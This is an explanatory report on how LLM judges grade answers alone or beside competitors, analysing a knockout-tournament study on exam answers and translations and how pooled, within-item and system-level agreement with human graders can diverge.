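# Whether Seeing Other Answers Helps or Hurts an LLM Judge, and What Task Difficulty Has to Do with It

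## How a judge grades an answer alone and beside others

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that grades or compares texts, usually ones written by other models. For example, a company choosing between two chatbots can ask both the same questions and have a third model grade the answers. People use LLM judges because many questions worth asking a chatbot have no single right answer that a program could look up, and human graders are slow and expensive.

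*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic test of LLM judges. It treated human evaluation as the gold standard and the judge as a cheap substitute. Researchers still usually do the same, and they keep checking judges against people because a judge's score is useful only to the extent that it tracks the score a human grader would give. On MT-bench, the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human expert in 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, while two human experts agreed with each other in 81%.

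A judge can grade each answer alone or beside competing answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with experts equally often either way, though grading alone produced more ties. The later *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) compared answers in a tournament, which brought judges closer to human graders on university exams but moved the strongest judge further from them on machine translation.

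### The grading formats

Suppose an exam asks, for four points, why binary search needs a sorted list. Binary search finds an entry by checking the middle of the list, discarding one half and repeating. Answer 1 reads: "The order tells you which half the target is in, so you can discard the other half." Answer 2 reads: "A sorted list takes less time to read." The table shows three ways to present these answers to a judge. The two scoring prompts are modelled on the exam prompts of Sandan and colleagues, and the third prompt on the default prompt of Zheng and colleagues. The judge's outputs are invented.

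| Format | What goes into the prompt | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated scoring, first call | "Grade this answer from 0 to 4 for correctness and relevance; half points allowed." The question. Answer 1. | "Gives the right reason. Score: 3.5/4" |
| Isolated scoring, second call | The same instruction and question. Answer 2. | "Mentions speed, not why order matters. Score: 1.5/4" |
| Side-by-side scoring | "Grade both answers from 0 to 4 by how well they answer the question; half points allowed." The question. Answer 1. Answer 2. | "Only the first explains what the order is for. Answer 1: 4/4. Answer 2: 0.5/4" |
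| Pairwise choice | "Which answer is better? Reply A, B, or C for a tie." The question. Answer 1 as A. Answer 2 as B. | "A explains the mechanism and B does not. Verdict: A" |

In isolated scoring, the judge grades each answer in a separate call, with nothing carried over from the first call to the second. In side-by-side scoring, the judge scores both answers in one call, so each score can depend on the other answer. In pairwise choice, the judge picks the better answer without scoring either, and it could pick "A" whether both answers are excellent or both are hopeless.

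The names of these formats vary between papers. Isolated scoring is also called "pointwise", "individual" or "single answer" grading, and "pairwise" can mean either of the formats with two answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes these two as pairwise scoring and pairwise ranking. The basic formats have hardly changed since 2023, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives templates for scoring one answer and for choosing between two.

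Changing the format can also change the grading criteria. In the exam prompts of Sandan and colleagues, the judge grades a single answer on correctness and relevancy, but grades a pair on how well the answers address the question. Their translation prompts list clarity, accuracy and grammar in both formats, which makes for a cleaner comparison between the two.

Side-by-side scores can also differ in meaning. Sandan and colleagues keep the exam's own point scale, so 3 out of 4 should mean the same on every question. *The Path Matters* (2026) instead has its judge score several answers from 0 to 10 strictly relative to each other, then turns the scores into a ranking for each question. An 8 on one question therefore can't be compared with an 8 on another.

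With more than two answers, a judge can rank the whole list in one prompt. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o produce such a ranking either directly or after writing out its preference for every pair. On MT-bench, with six answers to each prompt, the direct ranking agreed with the human preference in 86.8% of pairs, and the ranking that followed the written preferences agreed in 83.7%. A list prompt gets long as answers are added, and the alternative is to build the ranking from many small comparisons. Comparing every pair among *N* answers takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten answers, and twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

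A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons. In Sandan and colleagues' version, the answers to a question are paired at random. The judge scores each pair side by side, and the higher-scoring answer advances. An answer without a partner advances automatically. The rounds continue until one answer remains. Each answer's final grade is the average of all the scores it received.

Suppose four answers compete, and A beats B 3 to 1.5 while D beats C 2.5 to 2. A then beats D 3.5 to 2 in the final. Averaging each answer's scores gives final grades of 3.25 for A, 2.25 for D, 2 for C and 1.5 for B. Ten answers need nine matches, since every match eliminates one answer. Because the order of two answers can sway a judge, the researchers also ran a version that had the judge score each pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

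In the tournament, the judge never sees more than two answers in one prompt, and nothing carries over from one match to the next. Any wider comparison reflected in the final grades comes from pairing winners with winners and from averaging. Sandan and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what the tournament does when they say it gives the judge a global perspective on the answers.

### What counts as comparative context

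In this report, an *item* is one question, source sentence or prompt. *Comparative context* is any other answer to the same item that the judge can read while grading, if the prompt presents it simply as another answer, with no assurance that it is right. The judge has this context in side-by-side scoring, pairwise choice, list ranking and every match in a tournament, but not in isolated scoring.

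A reference answer is different because the judge is supposed to grade against it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do so even when the right reference is replaced with a wrong one. A judge following instructions should then accept answers that match the wrong reference, but GPT-4o often didn't. On a set of science questions, its accuracy, measured against whichever reference it was given, fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. With comparative context, by contrast, a good judge should give a wrong neighbouring answer no weight as evidence of what is right.

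Graded examples include their marks and usually come from other questions. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the judge first scores an answer to a different question from the same category. That answer and its score are then added to the prompt for each answer under test, to establish what a given score means. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists labelled example pairs and reference answers as separate additions to the plain prompt, which contains two candidate answers.

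A batch of unrelated items puts several questions, each with its own answer, into one prompt, typically to make fewer model calls. The judge sees other answers, but they are to different questions, so they cannot show what a better answer to the one being graded would look like. They might still affect how harshly the judge grades.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gives each answer a random number, always below 3.99, and presents it as an earlier judge's score on a scale from 0 to 5. Because the number is random, it carries no information about the answer's quality. The answer text stays the same and the judge sees no second answer, so if grades change, the cause is the reported score.

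A model-written answer is a hard case when the prompt labels it as a reference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each maths question first, then put its solution in the judging prompt as the reference. Judgments that accepted a wrong answer fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. But nobody had verified those solutions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 of the GPT-4 references that came with MT-bench and found 15 wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

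Such a text originates as an ordinary answer but serves as a reference, and it is better classified by its role, which determines what the judge is supposed to do with it. Krumdick and colleagues measured the effect of wrong references using Cohen's kappa, an agreement score on which 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. On the subset of questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement between LLM judgments and human annotators was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Agreement did not fall when the reference belonged to a different question (0.50), which is about the closest thing to an unrelated item in these experiments. Because these texts were labelled as references, the result does not show that a wrong answer labelled "Answer 2" does the same harm.

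### Three measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores and the human scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Scoring every answer one point too low does not change the correlation.

Kendall's tau depends only on how the judge and humans order the answers. It is calculated by subtracting the number of answer pairs they order oppositely from the number they order the same way, then dividing the result by the total number of pairs.

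Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same winner as the humans. When there are no ties, it contains the same information as tau, but guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0.

Pearson correlation, pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau can differ widely on the same grades. Suppose human graders give three answers 1, 2 and 4 points and the judge gives them 2, 1 and 4. The judge has swapped the two weaker answers and got the best one right. Pearson correlation is 0.79, pairwise accuracy 0.67 and tau 0.33. Computing a correlation over all the answers in a dataset can also give a different result from computing it separately for each item.

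### A standard of comparison, or a distraction

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, trace the case for showing a judge other answers to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgement. They note that people often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one, and they ask whether the same is true of language models. One of their datasets had 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each. Judges either scored each summary from 1 to 10 or chose between summaries in pairs. In the pairwise method, summaries were ranked by the share of their comparisons they won.

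The judges were FlanT5 and Llama2-chat, open models that were small even at the time. When they scored summaries alone, the best reached rank correlations with human graders (Pearson correlation applied to ranks) of only 0.1 to 0.2. When they chose between pairs, most models with at least 3 billion parameters reached 0.3 to 0.5. Only part of this large gain comes from the format, and how much is unknown. Comparing every pair of 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 judgments per passage, while scoring them one by one takes 16, and averaging many rough judgments gives a steadier result than relying on one.

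More recent papers give a practical reason to compare answers. When a judge scores each answer alone, the scores bunch together. In *You're Hired* (2026), where an LLM interviews candidate models for a team, all ten candidates first scored 9 or 9.5 out of 10 despite visible differences in quality, so the researchers had the interviewer score the transcripts side by side. *AffectOmni* (2026) describes the same clustering and also addresses it by showing the judge all the answers to a prompt together.

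Other answers may also help the judge notice details it would have missed. *Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had models write extra answers to serve as "evaluation anchors". The judge compared each candidate with these extras, and its written criticisms went into the prompt for the final decision. GPT-4o's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 73.6% to 80.3%. Asking it 16 times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy to 76.7%, so nearly half of the gain did not require extra answers.

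Seeing other answers could instead distract the judge, because a comparison magnifies any difference between two answers, even an irrelevant one. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge had ranked second and rewrote them to be more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases when choosing between two answers, and in 9% when scoring each alone.

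The same researchers also built pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well, so the right result was a tie. Llama 3.3 70B gave both answers the same score in 93.2% of cases when it graded them separately, but declared a tie in only 3.2% when asked to choose between them. This makes the bunching of scores from separate grading look less like simply a defect. The re-scoring prompt in *You're Hired* says the judge must differentiate between candidates whose answers differ, which will spread the scores out whether or not the new differences are real.

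An answer can also lead the judge directly into error. Zheng and colleagues describe a shopping problem whose correct total is $280. GPT-4 solved it correctly when asked separately. But as a judge comparing answers of $115 and $295, it worked through the problem itself, got $295 and declared the second answer correct. A judge shown only the $295 answer might have made the same mistake.

Much of this evidence changes two things at once, because the judge sees a second answer and also picks a winner instead of giving a score. Wang and colleagues tested all three formats on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with a known preferred answer. With each format at its best setting, GPT-4o was right in 88.0% of cases with isolated scoring, 87.6% with side-by-side scoring and 90.5% with pairwise choice. Seeing the second answer therefore helped GPT-4o only when it had to pick a winner. The much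 smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.3% to 76.8% to 74.2% across the same formats, and the researchers' explanation is that using a second answer well takes a more capable judge.

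## The tournament experiment on exam answers and translations

In the tournament experiment, comparing translations moved two small judges slightly closer to human graders and a much larger one further away. This is the opposite of what we would expect if using a second answer well takes a capable judge, since a tournament of comparisons should then help strong judges most. The experiment began as Sandan's bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Competitive LLM Assessment* (2025), and Sandan and colleagues presented a shorter version at a workshop in Vienna in July 2025. The thesis explains several choices that the workshop paper doesn't.

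### From matches to grades

A tournament grade is the average of an answer's scores from all its matches, so it depends partly on the answer's opponents. In the version that Sandan and colleagues call debiased, the judge scores each pair in both orders, and the averaged scores decide the match.

Suppose W, X, Y and Z are four translations of one sentence, and the judge tends to favour whichever translation it reads first. With made-up scores out of 100, a debiased tournament could go like this:

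| Match | First order | Reverse order | Averages | Advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W against X | W 90, X 80 | X 90, W 80 | W 85, X 85 | X |
| Y against Z | Y 70, Z 60 | Z 64, Y 66 | Y 68, Z 62 | Y |
| X against Y | X 95, Y 60 | Y 70, X 91 | X 93, Y 65 | X |

The final grades are 89 for X, 85 for W, 66.5 for Y and 62 for Z. X finishes four points ahead of W even though they tied when the judge compared them. The published algorithm advances the first answer only if its score is strictly higher, so the tie sent X, the second answer, to the final. There X received a high score beside the weaker Y, an opportunity W did not have. If the judge had compared W and X only in the first order, W would have won 90 to 80 and gone to the final.

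Ties are probably common on exam questions worth only a few points, though neither the paper nor the thesis counts them.

The two accounts also differ on how answers are paired in the first round. The paper's text describes random pairs, while its pseudocode and the thesis pair consecutive answers. If a dataset always lists the answering models in the same order and nobody shuffled the list beforehand, consecutive pairing would match the same models in the first round on every question.

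A tournament of seven answers has six matches, so it takes six calls to the judge, where isolated scoring takes seven. The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of answers, *N*, and not with *N* log *N* as the thesis states. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a knockout to pick the best of several solutions to a maths problem, warns that a strong candidate can go out early after a difficult draw, though this rarely mattered in its tests. When the aim is to grade every answer, an early exit is also a problem because the loser's grade then rests on a single match.

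Debiasing doubles the number of calls. It also produces 24 scores for seven answers, while isolated scoring produces seven, and averaging more scores can improve agreement whether or not the judge sees other answers. The experiment did not test isolated scoring with the same number of scores per answer. Repeating the same prompt would have been a weak control because the researchers ran the judges at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness in the output. Varying the wording of the prompt would be a better control.

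### The exam answers, the translations and the judges

The exam answers come from *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built from ten computer science exams at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The questions ask for things like database queries, mathematical proofs and explanations of how a neural network works. Seven models answered the exams, and lecturers graded the answers as they would a student's, mostly on questions they had written themselves. On average, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, earned 59.4% of the points, the weakest, Llava, earned 21.5%, and students earned 45.3%.

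The thesis reports 1,120 graded answers, seven to each of 160 questions. The lecturers knew they were grading LLMs. Each answer has only one expert grade, so the data cannot show how closely two lecturers would agree.

About a fifth of the SciEx questions include an image, and the three judges in the tournament experiment read only text. On these questions, a second answer might contain information about the image that the judge cannot see. Comparison would then help for a reason that has little to do with how complex the grading is.

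The translations come from WMT, a conference that runs yearly machine translation competitions, and each has a human score from 0 to 100. Sandan took translations from 2023 and 2024 in languages the judges support, and kept only source sentences with at least four translations. The thesis reports 2,087 translations of 211 sentences, with 4 to 14 per sentence, while the paper gives the total as 2,100. The researchers also removed duplicate translations of the same sentence, because human graders had sometimes given identical texts different scores, which even an excellent judge could not match perfectly.

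The three judges are open models that Meta released in 2024: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters (1B below), Llama 3.2 with 3 billion (3B) and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion (70B). The prompts give the judge the role of a university professor grading an exam or a translation evaluator, and the prompts for German exams are in German. The judge writes an explanation before giving any score, and in a match one explanation covers both answers. The translation prompts name the criteria but don't define what a 60 or a 90 means, so the judge has to set its own scale, which may differ from match to match.

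### How agreement changed

The table gives the Pearson correlation between judge and human scores. For whole exams, the researchers added up each model's grades on each exam, which leaves only 70 totals to compare.

| Material | Judge | Isolated scoring | Tournament, one order | Tournament, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 1B | 0.400 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Exam questions | 3B | 0.365 | 0.541 | 0.558 |
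| Exam questions | 70B | 0.615 | 0.622 | 0.648 |
| Whole exams | 1B | 0.504 | 0.627 | 0.672 |
| Whole exams | 3B | 0.465 | 0.555 | 0.540 |
| Whole exams | 70B | 0.667 | 0.652 | 0.697 |
| Translations | 1B | 0.050 | 0.113 | 0.087 |
| Translations | 3B | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| Translations | 70B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.268 |

With debiasing, the 70B judge's score rose from 0.615 to 0.648 on exam questions and fell from 0.397 to 0.268 on translations. The drop was larger when the judge saw each pair of translations in only one order, so order may explain some of it, but most of it remained after debiasing.

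On translation, the tournament lowered only the 70B judge's correlation with human scores, leaving it barely ahead of the 3B judge. The 1B judge's correlation rose from 0.050 to 0.087 and the 3B judge's from 0.187 to 0.259, but both started low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line fit to the judge's scores accounts for. For the 1B judge, that share is below 1% even after the debiased tournament, compared with 16% for the 70B judge grading alone.

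On exams, the average gains hide large differences by language. The 3B judge's correlation rose from 0.176 to 0.689 on English exams but only from 0.545 to 0.563 on German ones. The 1B judge also improved greatly in English, but its correlation in German fell from 0.547 to 0.382, a bigger drop than the 70B judge's on translation. Sandan suggests that the small models were already near their limit in German. That is hard to reconcile with the 1B judge's drop, and it would be odd for small models to start out so much better at grading in German than in English.

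The tournament also lowered agreement on exams when Sandan added the correct answer to the prompt. The 3B judge's agreement fell from 0.452 in isolated scoring to 0.392 in the debiased tournament. The 70B judge's rose from 0.452 to 0.547, but both figures are below what it reached without the correct answer. By contrast, Dinh and colleagues had found that reference answers generally helped their judges on the same dataset. Whatever explains this conflict, a tournament can lower a judge's agreement on exam answers too.

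The tournament also made the judges less generous, which correlation does not measure. On exam questions of medium difficulty, for example, lecturers gave 1.80 points on average, while the 70B judge gave 3.72 when grading alone and 2.91 in the debiased tournament. The tournament average is still far too high, but someone who needs usable grades might value the improvement more than a small change in correlation.

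### How solid the numbers are

The paper reports an average gain of 0.07 for the debiased tournament, based on a printed average of 0.475. But the nine debiased correlations in the table average 0.464, and isolated scoring averages 0.406, so the gain is about 0.06. Both averages include the exam answers twice, once by question and once by exam. On translation alone, the three judges average 0.211 in isolated scoring and 0.205 in the debiased tournament, so there was no average gain.

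The thesis, however, states that the debiased tournament had the best average on translation. Both discrepancies would disappear if one of the three debiased translation correlations were 0.1 higher than printed. If the misprinted correlation were the 70B judge's, its true value would be 0.368, and most of the drop from 0.397 would disappear. But the paper's separate correlations for that judge's early and late eliminations, 0.317 and 0.158, fit the printed 0.268 better. The fall to 0.222 with a single order doesn't depend on the doubtful figure. The drop is therefore probably real, but its size after debiasing needs checking against the original scores.

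Neither account gives confidence intervals. For a correlation *r* calculated from *n* independent answers, a rough 95% margin is 2(1 − *r*²)/√*n*. For the 70B judge, this is about ±0.04 on exam questions, ±0.13 on whole exams and ±0.04 on translations. Its gains of 0.033 on exam questions and 0.030 on whole exams are smaller than these margins, while its drop of 0.129 on translations is more than three times the margin. The 1B judge's gain of 0.037 on translations is also too small to mean much.

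These margins are approximate. The true margins are wider because answers to the same question are not independent. But the difference between the two formats is usually more certain than either correlation alone, because both formats use the same human scores. Still, for the strongest judge, the evidence of a loss on translation is much better than the evidence of a gain on exams.

### The explanation and its three premises

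Sandan and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the tournament is more useful when grading is more complex, as with university exam answers. Translations may be simpler to grade, so a large model can do it well alone, and other answers "could introduce noise". Small models may still need the help of seeing other answers. The thesis adds that comparing answers may improve the reasoning that exam answers require, while judging a translation relies more on direct linguistic comparison.

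The explanation depends on three premises:

1. The 70B judge's agreement with human graders fell on translation.
2. Other translations caused the fall by adding noise to its scores.
3. They added noise because translations are simple to grade.

The evidence that agreement fell is a single correlation over the translations of all 211 sentences together. It does not show whether the judge got worse at telling which of two translations of the *same* sentence is better. Pairwise accuracy could have shown this, but Sandan reports it only for whole exams, explaining that human graders often give two answers the same score, whereas averaged tournament grades rarely tie. Leaving out the pairs that humans scored equally would have avoided this problem.

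On whole exams, the 70B judge's pairwise accuracy rose from 0.695 to 0.767 with debiasing. If the researchers compared every pair of models within each of the ten exams, the judge got 15 more of the 210 pairs right. No comparable figure exists for the translations, where the unexpected result occurred.

The other translations may not have caused the fall in correlation, because the tournament also changes how many scores go into each grade and matches winners with winners. A cleaner test would have the judge score every translation once alone and once beside a randomly chosen competitor, with no further rounds. The paper names a single round of pairs as a baseline, but it estimates the result from the answers that lost in the first round, which are a selected group. Even if the other translations did cause the fall, a lower correlation alone doesn't show whether they added random noise to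 the scores or pushed them consistently in one direction.

The claim that translations are simple to grade has the least support. The researchers never measured grading difficulty. The 70B judge working alone agreed with humans less on translations than on exam questions, which is surprising if translations are easier for it to grade. Within the exams, the tournament helped most on the questions that lecturers had labelled easy, which also fits the explanation poorly.

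The judge's low agreement on translation may partly reflect inconsistent human scores. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gives 0.48 as the typical correlation between two people using a common WMT method, in which annotators mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100, so the judge's 0.397 is respectable by comparison. But in the same paper, a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored translations one at a time, and its correlation with native speakers was at least 0.73 in each of five languages. The texts and annotators were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that Llama 3.1 70B was close to the best possible result.

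### Newer judges

All three judges belong to one model family and are now two years old. The drop may be specific to Llama 3.1 70B, since no other large model took part. No one appears to have repeated the tournament with newer judges.

The closest test, a simpler one, comes from *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked errors in English–Russian translations, shown either one at a time or two side by side. *Beyond Prompts* measured how often each model's error-based scores agreed with human experts on which translation was better. Seeing both translations raised agreement from 67.0% to 68.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 68.0% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and left it at 65.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

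With only 300 pairs, a change of one or two points means little, but none of the three strong judges got worse at choosing between translations of the same sentence. This makes it unlikely that seeing a second translation generally harms a capable judge. The finding doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Popov and colleagues ran no tournament and measured the ordering within each sentence, while Sandan and colleagues correlated scores across all sentences.

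## What it means to agree with human graders

A judge can get better at ordering translations of the same sentence while its correlation with human scores across all sentences falls. The 70B judge's drop from 0.397 to 0.268 in the tournament therefore doesn't show that it got worse at comparing translations.

### Three levels of agreement

| Level | What researchers compare | Question it answers |
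|---|---|---|
| Pooled agreement | Judge and human scores for all answers to all items, in one list | Does a higher score mean a better answer, whatever the item? |
| Within-item agreement | The order of the answers to one item, averaged over items | Which answer to this item is best? |
| System-level agreement | Each system's average score | Which system writes better answers overall? |

The names of these levels vary, and some are misleading. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, call within-item agreement "input level". They use "item level" for a fourth measure, which correlates scores across each system's answers to different items. Translation researchers call an item a segment, and their "segment-level" agreement can be either pooled or within-item.

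The choice of level affects which judge looks best. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic graders, 18 of them LLM judges, using 12 measures of agreement with people. On a set of news summaries, no two measures produced the same ranking, and the rankings differed more between measures computed at different levels. Pooled Pearson correlation was the best of the 12 at telling graders apart, and its rankings were the most stable when the researchers split the data in half. These are good reasons to report it, as Sandan and colleagues did, but it can still be the wrong measure for the question being asked.

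### How pooled and within-item agreement come apart

Correlation is covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. Covariance is positive when the judge and the humans tend to score the same answers above average. When every item has the same number of answers, it splits exactly into two parts:

pooled covariance = covariance of the item averages + average covariance within items

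The between-item part reflects agreement about which items drew good answers. The within-item part reflects agreement about which answers to the same item are better. Suppose two judges each grade two answers to three items:

| | Human scores | Isolated judge | Side-by-side judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 90, 80 | 85, 85 | 80, 60 |
| Item 2 | 60, 50 | 55, 55 | 80, 60 |
| Item 3 | 30, 20 | 25, 25 | 80, 60 |
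| Between-item covariance with humans | – | 600 | 0 |
| Within-item covariance with humans | – | 0 | 50 |
| Pooled correlation with humans | – | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The isolated judge gives both answers in each pair the same score, but its pooled correlation is almost perfect because it gives higher scores to the items that humans scored higher. The side-by-side judge orders every pair correctly, but its scores aren't comparable across items. It gives 80 to one answer that humans scored 90 and to another that they scored 30.

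In this example, 96% of the variance in the human scores is between items and 4% is within them. If a judge's average score is the same on every item, its pooled correlation with the human scores can't exceed the square root of the within-item share, √0.04 = 0.2, however well it orders the answers to each item.

System-level agreement favours the side-by-side judge here. If one system wrote the first answer to each item and another wrote the second, their human averages are 60 and 50. The side-by-side judge gives them 80 and 60, while the isolated judge gives both 55. Raising or lowering the scores of all the answers to an item by the same amount does not affect a comparison of systems that answered the same items. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) builds on this by correlating the judge's and the humans' score differences between two systems, item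 by item. The square of that correlation is roughly the share of human annotation that the judge's scores can save without loss of precision. System-level and document-level agreement have also diverged in real evaluations, including WMT 2025.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports an extreme case from the English–German translations at WMT 2024. One scorer reads only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. Its within-item correlation with human scores is 0, but its pooled correlation is 0.262, which ranks it 13th of 26 scorers, ahead of several that do read the translation. Presumably it has learned which sentences are hard to translate well.

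DiIanni and Deutsch also picked a random amount for each sentence and added it to the human scores of all that sentence's translations, which kept their order the same. Of the four measures of agreement they tested, only pooled Pearson correlation fell. A side-by-side judge that resets its scale for every sentence would lower it in the same way.

LLM judges can also differ widely in how generous they are, which correlation doesn't measure. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve LLM judges graded essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. All twelve had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but one judge scored 30 points above the human graders on average and another scored 189 points below. If a judge's scores are to be turned into grades, a separate check is needed for whether they are too high or too low overall.

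### A possible reading of the translation drop

The tournament may have lowered the 70B judge's pooled agreement on translation by making its scores less comparable across sentences, while leaving its ranking of each sentence's translations intact or even improving it. The prompt doesn't define the scale, so a judge that sees two translations can express the same preference with scores of 90 and 70 or 60 and 40. That choice affects the pooled correlation, which combines scores from different sentences.

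This reading could also explain why agreement on exams didn't fall for the same judge. The exam prompts state how many points each question is worth, which limits how far the scale can drift. If the researchers correlated raw points, both the judge and the lecturers would also have given higher scores on questions worth more points, in either format, which would have raised the pooled correlation.

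However, nobody has shown that this reading is correct. The pooled correlation would drop in the same way if the judge had become worse at ordering translations of the same sentence. Splitting the covariance for each format would show where the loss occurred, using only the scores that Sandan and colleagues already have.

Losing the scale would still matter for some uses, such as finding the worst sentences in a translated book, which requires scores that mean the same thing from one sentence to the next. Choosing between two translations of the same sentence doesn't require this.

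### Choosing the best answer to one prompt

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) examines how far pooled agreement can mislead someone who needs to choose an answer. The study uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four answers written by Llama models. The judge scored each answer on its own from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with a reference score for each answer.

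The pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, and it fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. In the split above, the within-prompt part contributes √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the pooled 0.47. Nearly all of the pooled correlation therefore reflects agreement about which prompts drew good answers.

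The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations shrinks when more of the variation lies within prompts. On 512 maths problems, where 70% of the variance in correctness was between answers to the same problem, the pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-problem correlation was 0.30.

Landesberg measured how much the judge helps in choosing an answer by its *recovery*, the judge's gain over a random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best answer. Suppose four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice is worth 0.74 on average. If the judge ties all four, its choice is random and its recovery is 0%. Across the 5,000 prompts, the judge's recovery was 21.0%.

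Landesberg then found that recovery rose from 21.1% with isolated scoring to 61.2% with pairwise choice on 7,000 pairs of answers. Both figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject.

This gain did not carry over to choosing among four answers by comparing all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% when it scored each answer alone and 12.3% when it compared pairs. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% when it scored each answer alone and 68.6% when it compared pairs. These samples are small, but both models had lower recovery with pairwise comparison.

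Another problem with the large gain is that the reference scores probably don't come from people. They come from an earlier project, and Landesberg and Narayan (2025) say in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that GPT-5 supplied the reference scores in their experiments on Arena prompts. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge. If GPT-5 filled both roles, it is hard to explain a correlation of only 0.47, or GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% in the smaller test.

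The numbers would make more sense if a weaker model had produced the isolated scores. If GPT-5 then made the pairwise choices, part of the rise to 61.2% would come from using a better judge. The covariance split holds whichever model produced the scores, but the size of the gain from pairwise choice is uncertain, and the gain is not evidence of closer agreement with humans.

### How ties affect the comparison

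Ties explain much of the difference between the formats in Landesberg's pairs. When the judge graded each answer on its own, it used only about 20 different scores and tied 59.8% of the 7,000 pairs. With pairwise choice, it tied 3.9%. The reference scores favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs tied in isolation, or about seven in eight. With pairwise choice, the judge picked a winner in 97.9% of these and reached 78.5% accuracy.

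By contrast, Tripathi and colleagues constructed answers that were equally good, so a tie was the right result. Whether a format that rarely produces ties is an improvement depends on how often the answers differ in quality.

Breaking ties alone is not enough to make the judge accurate. In a separate test on 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

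Researchers also have to decide how to count ties, and their choice can completely change the comparison between formats. The table applies three methods to the 7,000 pairs. The last row is calculated from the tie rates and the first row.

| How the judge's ties count | Isolated scoring | Pairwise choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 75.2% | 81.1% | 6 points |
| Half right | 60.5% | 80.6% | 20 points |
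| Wrong | about 30% | about 78% | 48 points |

None of these methods gives the judge credit for a tie when humans also scored the answers equally, which matters for translation because human ties are common there. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) compared translations of the same sentence, using data for three language pairs from WMT 2022. Expert annotators tied 42% to 53% of the translation pairs, mostly because they found no errors in either translation. LLM judges tied 47% to 70%, while two leading trained metrics with decimal scores tied at most 1.3%.

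Deutsch and colleagues show how misleading this can be with six human scores: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and a second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If matching a human tie counts as correct, the first grader gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second gets 9. But three versions of Kendall's tau from past WMT evaluations leave out the pairs that humans tied, so the second grader scores a perfect 1.0 and the first scores 0.78. A tournament's averaged grades rarely tie, so these versions of tau would favour the tournament over isolated scoring in the same way.

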